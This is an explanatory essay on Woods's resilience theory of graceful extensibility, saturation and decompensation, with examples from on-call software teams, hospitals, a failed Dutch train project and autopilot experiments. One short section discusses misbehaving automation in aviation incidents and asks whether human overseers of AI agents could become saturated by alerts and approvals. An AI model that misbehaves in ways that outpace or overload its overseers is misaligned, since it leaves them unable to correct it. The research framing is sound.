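# Graceful Extensibility, Saturation and Decompensation: How Systems Run Out of Capacity to Adapt

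## What the theory claims and the terms it uses

A system has graceful extensibility if it can extend its capacity to adapt when surprising events challenge its limits. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who studies how people and machines work together in risky settings, coined the term and published a general theory around it in 2018. He intends the theory to cover hospitals, space missions, software companies and any other system that people run for a purpose. Its core claims are that every system has a finite capacity to adapt, that events will keep challenging that capacity, and that a system that has used it up is liable to collapse.

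### One shift on call

Suppose two engineers are on call for an online payment service from eight in the morning until eight at night. When something breaks, an alert goes to their phones and they fix it. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large software services, puts the average work per incident at six hours, counting the diagnosis, the repair, the written review and the bug fixes. At that rate, one engineer can handle two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and two engineers working separately can handle perhaps four.

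At nine a disk fills up, and one engineer clears it using the runbook, the team's collection of written procedures. At ten a server dies and software moves its traffic to a spare. At noon a fault appears that nobody has seen before. The engineers work out that a minor feature is causing it, switch the feature off, and postpone writing reviews of the morning's faults to make time for a proper repair. At two a fourth fault takes up the second engineer's time. Customers have noticed nothing so far, and the chart of successful payments is flat. At half past two the main database slows down and nobody is free to look. Customers' apps resend unanswered requests, which slows the database further, and by three the service is down.

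An adaptive unit (Woods writes "unit of adaptive behavior") is anything that can adjust its own behavior to meet demands. Each engineer is one, and so are the team, the company and the software that moved traffic off the dead server. The full disk and the dead server were inside the team's competence envelope, the range of situations that its plans, procedures, automation and resources already handle well, but the noon fault was outside it. The engineer Lorin Hochstein uses much the same case in *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity about software failures. He writes that operators have to improvise when a failure is completely new.

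When they improvise, they draw on adaptive capacity, the potential of a person, team or system to change how it acts when conditions change. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, stresses that this potential has to exist before a disruption occurs. The engineers could switch off a feature at noon because somebody had built the switch months earlier, and because they knew the service well enough to judge that using the switch was safe.

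Capacity for maneuver is the part of a unit's range of responses that is still available for the next demand. At eight the pair had plenty, but by two both were busy and had already used the option of postponing the reviews. They had reached saturation, the state in which current demands have used up a unit's capacity for maneuver, although nothing on the payments chart showed it. Risk of saturation compares the remaining capacity for maneuver with what present and coming demands will need. It can therefore rise without any change in the team, since one free engineer is enough on a quiet Sunday but too few on the afternoon of a big release.

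Brittleness is a rapid fall in performance when events push a system past the edge of its competence envelope, as happened in the half hour before three o'clock. Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness. A team with more of it might have called the database specialists at noon, while it still had someone free to brief them. Decompensation is a two-phase failure, in which a system first offsets a growing disturbance and then collapses when it can offset no more. The day as a whole followed this pattern.

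Response lag is the time from the start of a disturbance until a countermeasure takes effect. Even an available engineer might have needed five minutes to see the alert, twenty to find the cause and ten to put a fix in place, while the database kept getting worse. A circuit breaker has a much shorter lag because it automatically halts or slows activity when a measurement crosses a preset limit. For example, software that turned away new requests once the database took more than two seconds to answer would have annoyed some customers but might have kept the service up for the rest. However, somebody has to choose the measurement and the limit in advance, and the circuit breaker doesn't help with problems that show up elsewhere.

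### Where the theory came from

The theory comes from resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the early 2000s. According to Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods helped found the field in response to several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for which he was an advising investigator. According to Increment's *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (2021), the field's central question is how people, from emergency doctors to software engineers, keep complex systems working under continuous challenge.

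In *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, a chapter in the field's founding book from 2006, Woods pointed out that all systems adapt, so "resilience" must mean more than adaptability to be a useful term. He reserved it for how well a system handles disruptions that fall outside its existing mechanisms for adapting. In another chapter, *Incidents*, Woods and Cook treated disruptions as evidence of where a system's limits lie and how it behaves near them.

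Most of that evidence comes from fieldwork. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, written for a 2016 guide from the International Risk Governance Center, Woods lists studies of intensive-care staff working at or near saturation, emergency rooms changing how they work as patient numbers climb, and firefighting in cities. In a successful case from spaceflight, shuttle controllers became skilled at handling anomalies even though they expected the next one to differ from anything they had rehearsed. Woods later added evidence from companies that run large websites, where outages and near-outages are common even among the best.

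He concludes from this work that systems as designed are more brittle than the people responsible for them realize, but fail less often than that would suggest because some people in some roles fill the gaps. He repeated this general finding in a lecture to the IEEE Control Systems Society. Case studies are good evidence of how people fill these gaps but poor evidence of how often they do, since researchers tend to pick cases with a dramatic success or failure.

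Woods distinguished the competing uses of the word "resilience" in 2015 and published the full theory in 2018, with ten propositions he calls proto-theorems.

### Four meanings of resilience

In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, Woods (2015) groups uses of the word "resilience" under rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Each concept gives a different way to interpret the payment outage.

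Rebound means recovering from a shock and returning to normal. Someone who understands resilience this way would measure how long the service took to come back after three o'clock and check whether any payments went missing, but would mostly ignore the busy morning.

Robustness is the ability to withstand known threats. Woods's 2022 slides on the website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describe it as adjusting the competence envelope to handle disruptions that designers have modeled well. By this standard, the responses to the full disk and the dead server were successes, and the slow database exposed a gap to close. The team writes a runbook entry for slow databases and installs the circuit breaker to widen the envelope. This work is useful, but it helps with the next unforeseen fault only to the extent that it frees up the engineers' time.

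An investigator interested in graceful extensibility would look most closely at the period from noon to half past two, when the team had left its script and was still coping. Woods would ask what the team drew on to cope beyond its script. Here it drew on a feature switch, two experienced people and permission to put off paperwork. The investigator would also ask what else the team could have called on, and how early it would have had to ask for it.

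Sustained adaptability is a company's ability to go on adapting over years as its services, customers and staff change. *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes how Google's reliability teams cap operational work at half of each engineer's time, because a team that spends its days on urgent problems never gets to the projects that would reduce them. A company that responded to the payment outage by thanking the two engineers and adding another product to their rota would show poor sustained adaptability, however quickly it had restored the service.

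A system can do well on one of the four senses of resilience and poorly on another. A service that goes down every week for a new reason and recovers in ten minutes has excellent rebound, but its engineers may be close to exhaustion.

### Graceful extensibility and graceful degradation

In Surfing Complexity's *Resilience* (2025), Hochstein explains Woods's term "graceful extensibility" as a combination of two ideas from software engineering. The first is graceful degradation, a long-standing term for a system's ability to keep working at a reduced level when parts of it fail. His example is a web application that loses a few features instead of returning errors to everybody. The second is software extensibility, the practice of designing programs so that programmers can later add features nobody had anticipated. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues,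 2021), which applies the theory to a failed Dutch high-speed train project, also traces the name to software extensibility.

A degrading system gives something up, usually as its designers planned, while an extending system gains a new response. In the Increment interview, Woods puts a "gracefully degrading mode" under robustness, as a way to keep working under a threat that the designers understand.

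Graceful degradation and graceful extensibility can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the payment engineers drop a feature because they are following the runbook, the service is degrading gracefully. If they work out on the spot that the feature is making the fault worse and that payments matter more, they have changed the system's priorities in response to a surprise. Woods counts new priorities among the things a system can bring in as it passes its boundary.

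Recent AI research has used graceful extensibility to mean something closer to robustness. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), on AI agents that act through a physical or simulated body, defines it as performance declining gracefully and predictably once stress exceeds the system's adaptive capacity. Its indicator is the largest stress at which the system still performs acceptably. This is sensible to measure, but Woods's term refers to the ability to find a new response on reaching the limit, and a system could score very well on this indicator without having that ability.

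### Two assumptions and three ways to fail

Woods derives the theory from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change continues. In Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), Hochstein grants that these sound banal but argues that designers ignore them. Designers tell themselves they will build the system right next time, even though they will again be short of time and staff.

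Woods's online course lists a further property, that surprise is fundamental. Hochstein thinks this follows from the other two, finite resources and change. One argument for this is that a team with finite resources can prepare for only some of the situations it might meet, and as the world changes, it will eventually meet one it didn't prepare for. The argument doesn't establish how soon that will happen. A thermostat in a sealed room also has finite resources and faces some change, but it may run for decades without a surprise. Finding out how often a real system reaches its limits requires observing it.

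Because resources are finite, systems also have to trade efficiency against readiness. Hochstein's example is how "hot" a company runs its servers. Packing more work onto fewer machines saves money every day but leaves less spare capacity when traffic jumps. People who are fully booked likewise have little room for unexpected work.

Woods uses "surprise" to mean a model surprise, an event that does not fit the picture of the world on which plans rest. Rarity alone does not make an event a surprise in this sense. In the interview with Increment, he recalls that Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. Planners there knew what a flood was but had the frequency wrong. By contrast, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, existing guidelines called for aggressive treatment of low blood oxygen, and doctors had to learn that this could be an over-response. An informal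 network of physicians formed to work out better care, which Woods gives as an example of graceful extensibility. His example of brittleness is from the same months, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals new guidance several times a day and the hospitals struggled to keep up.

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, name three patterns of failure: decompensation, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck in outdated behavior. The payment team decompensated, meaning that it ran out of capacity to adapt as one disturbance followed another. Woods says the danger in such cases is that responses are too slow and out of date to keep up with events. A team can offset this danger through anticipation, which means acting on early signs of a crunch while it still has the capacity to respond.

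Units work at cross-purposes when each does what makes sense locally but the result is bad for the whole. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues studied how such local strategies interact in a hospital. A ward short of beds can protect itself by leaving admitted patients in the emergency department, which then has less room for patients arriving by ambulance.

A system gets stuck in outdated behavior when it relies too heavily on what worked before. Woods's example is Columbia, where NASA discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries because it was under pressure to meet production goals. One pattern can also lead to another. If the payment engineers had spent an hour restarting servers at noon because restarting had always worked, they would have reached saturation sooner.

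### Speed and simultaneous demands in AI

Woods has begun to apply the theory to AI. His slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025) report a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Misbehaving automation could raise the tempo of a situation, and the misbehavior could occur in phases of flight when the crew had less time than expected to diagnose it. Too many alerts could hide the cues the crew needed. Cockpit automation is very different from an AI agent that writes software or runs a business process, so the parallel justifies investigation but doesn't establish a result about AI.

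The theory raises a question about speed. If an AI failure can be over before the people responsible for it can respond, what use is their capacity to adapt, and what would have to be in place beforehand? It also raises a question about simultaneous demands. As AI systems produce more alerts to answer, actions to approve and work to check, when do the people overseeing them reach saturation, and would anyone notice it approaching?

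## The ten propositions and how well they are supported

Woods wanted to explain why some organizations keep adapting for decades while others adapt well once and fail when conditions change again. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) highlights one of his requirements for such a theory, that it give a unit a way to "adjust how it adapts". For example, a payment team that repairs its database after an outage has adapted, and if it also decides to call the database specialists at the second fault of the day instead of the fourth, it has changed how it adapts.

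Woods presents his ten propositions as derived from two assumptions: that resources are finite and that change continues. He calls them "proto-theorems", which is suitably cautious. Moerman and colleagues, who compared the propositions with the history of the Dutch train project, report that Woods suggested they need further empirical testing.

### The propositions in plain words

Woods divides the propositions into three groups. The examples below come from the payment service and its two on-call engineers.

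Managing the risk of saturation:

1. Every adaptive unit has a finite capacity to adapt. The two engineers can handle perhaps four incidents in a shift.
2. Events will keep occurring outside any unit's limits. At noon a fault appears that no runbook covers.
3. Every unit risks saturation, so every unit needs some way to extend its capacity. The engineers postpone their written reviews to make time for a repair.

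Networks of adaptive units:

4. No unit can manage its risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate. When the main database slows down, the engineers need the database specialists.
5. Neighboring units can extend or restrict a unit's capacity. A product team can postpone a risky release while the engineers are busy, or go ahead with it and give them more to do.
6. Units that pursue their own goals put pressure on their neighbors, which changes what the neighbors give priority to. The sales department promises customers a launch date, and the engineers cut back on testing.

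Outmaneuvering constraints:

7. Units perform differently near saturation than far from it, so they need a base capacity for ordinary work and an extended capacity for work near the limits, and the two compete for resources. An engineer held in reserve for emergencies can't spend the whole day building new features.
8. Every unit is local, and no position in the network gives a view of everything. The engineers see error rates, while the help desk hears from customers whose payments failed.
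9. Every viewpoint hides something, but people can overcome this by comparing viewpoints. The help desk mentions that all the complaints involve one bank, and the engineers now know where to look.
10. A unit's beliefs about its own and others' capacity never match reality exactly, and keeping the gap small takes continuing effort. The company thinks it has two experienced engineers on call, but one of them joined last month.

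### What follows from the two assumptions

Three of the ten propositions follow more or less directly from the premises that resources are finite and change continues, four need a further premise, and three are generalizations from observation. This sorting is rough because several propositions combine a logical point with an empirical one.

Capacity is finite almost by definition. Any response uses up something, such as an engineer's time or a spare server, so a unit with finite resources can make only so many responses at once. This is a weak claim, because a finite capacity can still be larger than any demand that ever arrives. Similarly, every unit has a local position, because a unit with finite resources can't observe everything. There will also be some mismatch between a unit's beliefs about its capacity and its actual capacity, because beliefs about a changing system go out of date.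 However, the assumptions of finite resources and change don't determine how large the mismatch is, and it could be too small to matter.

The claim that events will keep occurring outside a unit's limits depends on a premise about the size of demands, since a unit like the thermostat in a sealed room may never face a demand it can't handle. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015) offers such a premise, stating that whatever a system's breaking point, there is always a non-zero probability that something will exceed it. It uses the fairy tale of the houses of straw, wood and brick as a comparison, since a stronger material only moves the breaking point further away.

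Even this premise is slightly too weak. If the probability of exceeding the limit is 1% every year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after a century and approaches certainty over time. But suppose a system improves faster than the demands on it grow, so that the probability is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The probability never reaches zero, yet there is an even chance that nothing will ever exceed the limit. Woods therefore needs the stronger premise that the yearly probability doesn't shrink too fast. This is plausible for hospitals and software companies, because they tend to respond to improvements by taking on more work, but it is an empirical claim about how such organizations behave.

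Woods goes further in the abstract of his lecture to the IEEE Control Systems Society, saying that systems "regularly experience surprise" at their boundaries. Evidence can count against this claim, so it is more useful than the claim that a surprise will come eventually, which no number of years without one could refute.

The third proposition, that an adaptive unit needs a way to extend its capacity, applies only to units that somebody wants to survive, such as a service or a company. Software companies routinely let an overloaded server crash and start an identical one, because they care about the service and not the individual server.

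The claim that no unit can manage its risk of saturation alone holds only if demands will eventually exceed any one unit's capacity, even when it stretches. Neighbors can help only if they have capacity to spare, and they may not if the same event has hit them. Woods means the claim to hold at every scale. A group of cooperating teams is itself a larger unit with finite capacity, so cooperation can raise the limit but can't remove it.

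Finite resources force a unit to trade off base capacity against extended capacity only when it has no waste left to eliminate. A team with a confusing monitoring tool can replace it and get faster at handling both routine and unfamiliar faults. Once the team has made all such improvements, any time it spends preparing for unfamiliar faults must come out of routine work.

The remaining propositions, about neighbors, pressure and the value of comparing viewpoints, rest on observation. Finite resources and continuing change don't imply that a product team will notice that the engineers are struggling, that a sales promise will lead to less testing, or that people who compare viewpoints will correct each other. If the engineers and the help desk rely on the same faulty dashboard, comparing viewpoints may only make them more confident in the same mistake.

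### What continuing surprise means for hazard lists

If events will keep falling outside what people have planned for, nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete. The payment team might have a runbook covering forty faults and add a forty-first after the noon fault, but it still wouldn't know how many were missing. The next software release may also create faults that didn't exist when the team wrote the runbook.

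Complete lists are possible within a closed model. For example, an engineer can sometimes list every state of a small railway signaling program and check each one. But that list leaves out events outside the program, such as a flood in the equipment room.

Hazard lists are still useful, since known faults recur and a good runbook frees up time for unknown ones. For this reason, *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023), a set of 91 definitions for people who protect power, transport and other critical infrastructure, treats risk management and resilience management as complementary. Risk management deals with specific, foreseeable threats. Resilience management assumes that some risks are unpredictable and some are unavoidable, and aims to improve a system's general ability to deal with disruptions as they emerge.

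A team can also check its list of hazards against past incidents. If 45 of last year's 50 incidents involved listed hazards, the list covered 90% of incidents, but the other five may have caused most of the damage. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because its operators have dealt with every listed hazard still has to explain who would respond to an unlisted one, and how quickly.

### Why pressure for efficiency removes spare capacity

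The benefit of spare capacity is visible only occasionally. Suppose incidents at the payment company occur independently, on average one every two shifts, and that one engineer can handle two per shift while a pair can handle four. One engineer would be enough on about 98.6% of shifts. Counting only day shifts, a lone engineer would face three or more incidents about five times a year, while a pair would face five or more about once in sixteen years. A manager who removes the second engineer saves a salary immediately and may see no difference for a couple of months. Real faults often come in clusters, so the true risk is probably higher in both cases.

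The two kinds of capacity also need different measures of success. In Moerman and colleagues' version of the theory, a unit far from saturation improves by reaching the same performance with fewer resources, while a unit near saturation improves by getting more performance from the resources it has. A company that judges its on-call team by cost per incident measures only the first kind of improvement, so it counts the second engineer as waste.

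Woods also relies on a finding by Jean Carlson and John Doyle that systems optimized for particular disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones. In *Resilience is a Verb*, he argues that this trade-off gets worse over time because effective leaders use each improvement to do more, faster and in more complicated ways. This is the main reason to expect that improvements won't steadily reduce the chance of exceeding a limit. If the payment company automates clearing full disks, it could keep the saved hours free for surprises, but in Woods's account it will more often give the engineers another product.

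An organization can lose extended capacity without cutting its budget. Woods describes how managers interpret a surprise as someone's failure to follow the plan and respond by enforcing the plan more strictly. People stop improvising when they expect to be punished if a fix goes wrong. They also become less willing to help other teams, because time spent helping counts against their own targets. The number of engineers on call stays the same, but they can do less when something unfamiliar happens.

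Making failure less likely also costs money. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* describes development and operating costs as rising in proportion to the breaking point designers choose. A company that tried to prepare for everything would therefore run out of money, so it is reasonable to accept some risk. But a company can choose a sensible level of risk only if it knows roughly where its limits are.

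### Why organizations misjudge their limits

According to Woods, the people responsible for a system easily become overconfident about where its limits are. One cause is what he calls the fluency law, that people who adapt well make the work look easier than it is, so others underestimate its demands. A manager who saw only the flat payments chart at two o'clock would reasonably conclude that the day's four faults had been routine.

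Another cause is that people learn where a limit is mainly by coming close to it. An organization that stays far from its limits has little evidence about them, and the lessons of its last crisis may no longer apply because it has since changed its systems. To learn more, some software companies deliberately cause small failures in live services and watch how people and machines respond. Woods presents this practice as a way to learn from events near the limit before a large one happens.

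Organizations also explain warnings away. Woods lists three common rationalizations: surprises are rare, improvements have already made them less likely or less serious, and poor responses come from people who broke the rules. He rejects all three as wrong "empirically, technically, and theoretically", which is too sweeping, since a company whose incidents have fallen by half has some evidence that its improvements worked. He argues more convincingly that a falling incident count doesn't rule out a growing risk of disaster. In his view, as systems get larger and more interdependent, average performance improves while the proportion of large collapses rises.

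The claim that organizations are usually overconfident has less support. Researchers in this field often study accidents, and an organization that overestimates its capacity is more likely to have one. A company that underestimates its capacity wastes money on reserves it doesn't need, and nobody investigates. The mechanisms Woods describes do give reasons to expect overconfidence, especially where managers don't see successful improvisation, but it is uncertain how common overconfidence is.

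### Recognizing brittleness before a collapse

Woods's working definition of brittleness, in his 2016 guide chapter, is too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. A critic might object that nobody can tell how much is too little until the system has collapsed. If so, "the service went down because it was brittle" explains nothing, and the theory fits every possible outcome, because the only evidence of whether a system had enough graceful extensibility is whether it survived.

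The usual way of assessing resilience is open to this objection. Mentges and colleagues treat graceful extensibility as one aspect of adaptive capacity, which is close to Woods's description of it as the extended form. But they also hold that analysts can judge the quality of a system's capacities from performance curves, which plot how well the system works before, during and after a disruption. Analysts can learn little from such a curve about what would happen beyond the system's limits until a disruption has tested those limits.

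Woods responds by proposing to measure remaining capacity instead. An observer who checked the engineers' workload at two o'clock could have predicted that one more serious fault would bring the service down. That prediction isn't circular, because it could have been wrong.

Materials scientists routinely make predictions of this kind. They can establish that glass is brittle, for example, by breaking a sample. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) applies the idea to systems in general and defines brittleness as the ratio of hardness to ductility. Roughly, a system is hard if it performs well in normal operation, and ductile if its performance declines gradually outside normal operation. A software company can measure both by overloading a copy of its service. Hospitals are harder to test because they have no copy to overload and their staff may behave differently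 in a drill.

Tests on simulated household tasks suggest that measuring effort can reveal differences between methods that success rates miss. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* compares ten methods for controlling AI agents. Two of them succeed about equally often, at 56.3% and 55.8%, but one needs 4.8 times as much extra work as the other to recover from disruptions. The experiment doesn't show that the method that needs more work would collapse sooner in real use, but a further experiment could test this.

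Measuring remaining capacity only partly answers the objection. Counting free engineers, unused servers and postponable tasks measures the responses a team already has. Graceful extensibility also includes responses nobody has thought of yet, and two teams with the same number of free engineers could differ greatly in their ability to find new responses. Researchers could test this ability by giving many teams unfamiliar faults in exercises, scoring how they cope, and checking whether the scores predict which teams later suffer collapses. Without such a test, ample remaining capacity is better evidence that a team can take on more work of a familiar kind than that it can handle a surprise.

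### A test against a failed train project

The case studies behind the theory make its mechanisms believable, especially where researchers compare people who found extra capacity in time with people who had lost it or run out. The cases are a weaker test of the theory as a whole, because Woods knew many of them before he wrote the propositions.

Moerman and colleagues made what they call a first attempt to test the theory on a new case, the Fyra V250, a high-speed train intended to run between Amsterdam and Brussels. Its introduction took more than eleven years. The Dutch and Belgian operators had little experience with high-speed trains, so they signed a contract that made the supplier responsible for both design and construction. This shifted risk to the supplier but gave the operators few chances to monitor the work and spot problems. Service began five years late, on December 9, 2012,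 in winter and despite technical failures in trial runs. On January 17 the operators withdrew every train, after ice caused one to lose a base plate and others kept breaking down. The existing Benelux service had already ended, and passengers had no fallback.

The researchers broke the ten propositions down into 24 specific patterns and looked for each one in reports, videos and internal memos, including material from a parliamentary inquiry. Of the 430 items they had coded, 176 related to the theory. They found matches for 21 of the 24 patterns. Pressure between organizations was the best-documented theme, with 18% of the relevant items. For example, the government, as the national railway's only shareholder, wanted high revenue but also demanded punctual trains. Overoptimism appeared in every phase, from the business case to the decision to start in December.

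The three patterns the researchers didn't find are central to the theory. They are capacity for maneuver as a quantity that people track, risk as a comparison between that quantity and coming demands, and the distinction between base and extended capacity. The researchers consider the first absence understandable because nobody can yet measure capacity for maneuver.

The score of 21 out of 24 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers sometimes asked whether events fit the theory and sometimes whether the people involved had thought in its terms. They marked capacity for maneuver as not observed because the organizations didn't recognize the idea, but marked its exhaustion by early technical and organizational problems as observed. They also counted ordinary risk management as managing the risk of saturation, although they noted that it didn't reflect that risk as the theory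 defines it.

The study has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. One person did all the coding, and the researchers didn't compare the evidence with a rival theory. They also chose the V250 because it had failed. Conflicting goals, optimistic schedules and poor coordination are common in large projects, including some that succeed, so finding them in a failure doesn't show that they caused it. A stronger test would compare several train introductions, with coders who didn't know how each one turned out.

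Even so, the researchers drew up practical guidelines and checked them with key people at the Dutch railway. They advise organizations to use past projects to show the limits of conventional risk management, assess how much base and extended capacity each unit needs, and periodically test whether units can extend their capacity when something unexpected happens. They also recommend that all the organizations in a project jointly track capacity for maneuver as a performance indicator, but someone must first work out how to measure it.

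## Measuring how much capacity is left

Engineers can measure capacity for maneuver exactly in flight control, because an aircraft's controls have a known range. An actuator is a device that moves a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail, which pitches the nose up or down. If u is the actuator's current setting and u_max is the furthest it can go in either direction, the share of its range still unused is

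1 − |u| / u_max

An actuator in its neutral position scores 1, and one at its stop scores 0. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) scores an aircraft with several actuators by its lowest actuator score at each moment, because spare range in one actuator may not help if another has none. Woods and Annaswamy worked together on earlier versions of this approach.

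### Keeping a reserve

An autopilot can hold back part of an actuator's range for the next problem. In Eraslan and colleagues' design, the actuator's limit is 3 and the top quarter of the range, from 2.25 to 3, is a buffer. When the autopilot wants a setting above 2.25, it uses a weighted average of that setting and the bottom of the buffer:

applied setting = (wanted setting + μ × 2.25) / (1 + μ)

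The number μ determines how strongly the autopilot protects its reserve. Suppose that after a fault the autopilot calls for a setting of 3.75, but the actuator's maximum is 3. With μ = 0, the actuator goes to 3 and no range remains unused. With μ = 4, the applied setting is (3.75 + 9) / 5 = 2.55, which leaves 15% of the range unused. With μ = 9, the setting is 2.4 and 20% remains. A higher μ brings the reserve closer to 25% but never above it.

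Keeping a reserve reduces performance. An actuator that moves less has less effect on the aircraft, so a climb takes longer than the pilot commanded. The autopilot relaxes its target to allow for the slower climb, and Eraslan and colleagues call the gap between the relaxed target and the original command "graceful command degradation". A large reserve would help with a second fault, but it could slow the climb so much that the aircraft can't complete its mission.

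The formula can also be misleading after damage. If a fault reduces an actuator to 20% of its normal effectiveness and half of its range is left, that half has only a tenth of the effect the full range used to have. The formula still gives 0.5, so a pilot needs to know how bad the damage is as well as how much range is left.

### When a pilot should take over

Autopilots commonly disengage when they can no longer handle the conditions, so the pilot may have to take over at the worst time. Eraslan and colleagues tested whether changes in remaining capacity could be used to choose a better time for the handover. Their subjects, mostly university students but also an airline pilot, used a joystick and laptop to keep a ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle.

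An autopilot flew a simulated aircraft, which suddenly became harder to control. A sound then signaled the subject to take over. Depending on the run, the sound came immediately, late, or when a computer detected an unusual change in capacity. The computer compared the rate of change with its usual average and gave the alert when the smoothed difference reached three standard deviations. Fifteen subjects faced a harsh fault and three faced a mild one.

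| | Autopilot alone | Late alert | Immediate alert | Capacity-triggered alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh fault: delay before alert | none given | 5.5 s | 0 s | 1.1 s |
| Harsh fault: tracking error | 478 | 383 | 354 | 348 |
| Harsh fault: roughness of transfer | not applicable | 216 | 82 | 26 |
| Mild fault: delay before alert | none given | 10 s | 0 s | 6.2 s |
| Mild fault: tracking error | 408 | 259 | 236 | 217 |
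| Mild fault: roughness of transfer | not applicable | 196 | 209 | 203 |

With the harsh fault, every handover to a human produced a smaller tracking error than leaving the autopilot in control. The capacity-triggered alert had the lowest error, but it was only 6 points lower than the immediate alert's, with standard errors of about 15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The difference in roughness was much larger. Roughness is the increase in tracking error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. The late alert was bound to do badly on this measure because subjects took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so the failing autopilot was flying for most of the second ten-second period. More surprisingly, waiting about a second gave a smoother transfer than an immediate alert, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

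With the mild fault, the advantage in smoothness disappeared, and the late alert had a slightly lower score than the other two. The capacity trigger may be useless for mild faults, or three subjects may have been too few to detect a benefit. Eraslan and colleagues also suggest that pilots sense changes in capacity and act on them, but the experiment didn't test this because a computer decided when to sound the alert.

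The failing autopilot showed the most spare capacity. After the harsh fault it scored 8.92, while the runs with human pilots averaged between 6.80 and 7.06. All these scores are higher than the published formula allows, so only their order is informative. The autopilot had fixed settings that suited the undamaged aircraft, and after the fault it wasn't using its actuators effectively. It had unused range because it was failing to correct the error. Similarly, an on-call engineer whose phone has lost its signal looks available. Spare capacity is therefore a good sign only if performance is also holding up.

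### Adjusting the reserve during a flight

In a second experiment, the pilot supervised the autopilot instead of replacing it. Ten people from the first experiment monitored a simulated F-16 fighter as two faults cut its actuators' effectiveness to 20% and then to 15%. A more advanced autopilot flew throughout, while the subjects watched a chart of remaining capacity and used a lever to set μ from 1 to 20. In training they had learned good values of μ for single faults and seen that those values stopped working when two faults combined.

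The subjects' choices produced an average score of 1.16, on a scale where 1 means the aircraft kept its intended reserve. Three autopilots working without a human scored 0.92, 0.84 and 0.81. Two of these ran out of actuator range many times and then failed to respond properly to the second fault. The supervised autopilot also stayed closer to the original command than one that used a fixed μ, with a degradation score of 0.0025 compared with 0.034.

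Tracking improved further when the autopilot received an estimate of how severe each fault was. However, the experimenters supplied this estimate automatically, so the result doesn't show that pilots could have provided it.

The comparison also favored the human subjects, because the autopilot with a fixed μ used a value of 50, far above any the subjects could select. A lower fixed value, or a simple rule that chose μ according to the severity of the fault, might have done just as well as the subjects did. The experiment supports adjusting the reserve to fit the situation, but it doesn't establish that a person has to make the adjustment.

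### How an organization stretches

Nobody can look up u_max for a hospital or a software team. Woods and John Wreathall proposed describing such organizations with the stress-strain diagram from materials science, which plots the force pulling on a metal bar (stress) against how far the bar stretches (strain). For an organization, stress is the demand on it and strain is how far it stretches to meet that demand.

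*Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012) explains the two regions of the diagram. In the uniform region, an organization meets rising demand smoothly within its normal procedures. For example, hospital staff work longer hours when more patients arrive. Past that region, gaps appear in the work, and the organization can carry more load only if it changes how it operates or finds extra resources. If it succeeds, it moves onto a new curve and can stretch further before it fails. Stephens and colleagues call the normal response first-order stretching and the reorganization second-order adaptation.

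The payment team left the uniform region at noon, when it had to improvise.

The diagram suggests several things to measure, including the size of the uniform region and how much extra demand the organization can take before failing. Woods and Wreathall also stress calibration, their term for an organization's ability to recognize which region it is in. A team that believes it is having an ordinary day won't call for help. Calibration is hard to score, though. Strigini points out that when an organization reorganizes and avoids a collapse, observers can't always be sure it would otherwise have collapsed.

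The diagram also represents demand as a single quantity, although four full disks and one unfamiliar database fault are different kinds of problem. It leaves out time as well. Strigini compares this with testing a material by slowly increasing the load, which may not predict how it responds to a sharp blow. A team that can handle four faults spread over a day may fail if all four arrive within a minute. The diagram is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about an organization than for calculating how much capacity it has left.

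### Slower recovery as a warning

Researchers in ecology and climate science have tried to detect an approaching collapse without knowing where the limit is. They look for critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point.

Suppose an engineer records a service's response time every minute, and a small disturbance pushes it above normal. If the service recovers at rate k, a share e^(−k) of the deviation is left after one minute. This share is 37% at k = 1 and 90% at k = 0.1. The engineer can detect this slower recovery without causing a disturbance. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) shows that, in this simple model, e^(−k) is also the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next. If k fell from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation would rise from 0.37 to 0.90. Random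 fluctuations would also accumulate, making their variance about ten times as large.

A system may reach a hard limit without first recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Its recovery rate depends on how strongly it corrects a small error at its present operating point. An actuator can correct small errors as strongly at 80% of its range as at 20%, and it loses this ability only when it reaches its stop. Likewise, engineers may clear each fault as quickly as ever until a fault arrives when none of them is free, although a lengthening queue of alerts might give some notice. *Dynamic tipping and cyclic folds, in a one-dimensional non-smooth dynamical system* (2023) makes this point mathematically for systems whose behavior changes abruptly at a boundary. Their recovery rate doesn't have to fall to zero before they tip, so slowing down can't show how close the boundary is.

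Road icing is a practical example, since it depends on crossing a temperature threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports no consistent slowing down before ice formed, though the preceding weather could be used as a warning.

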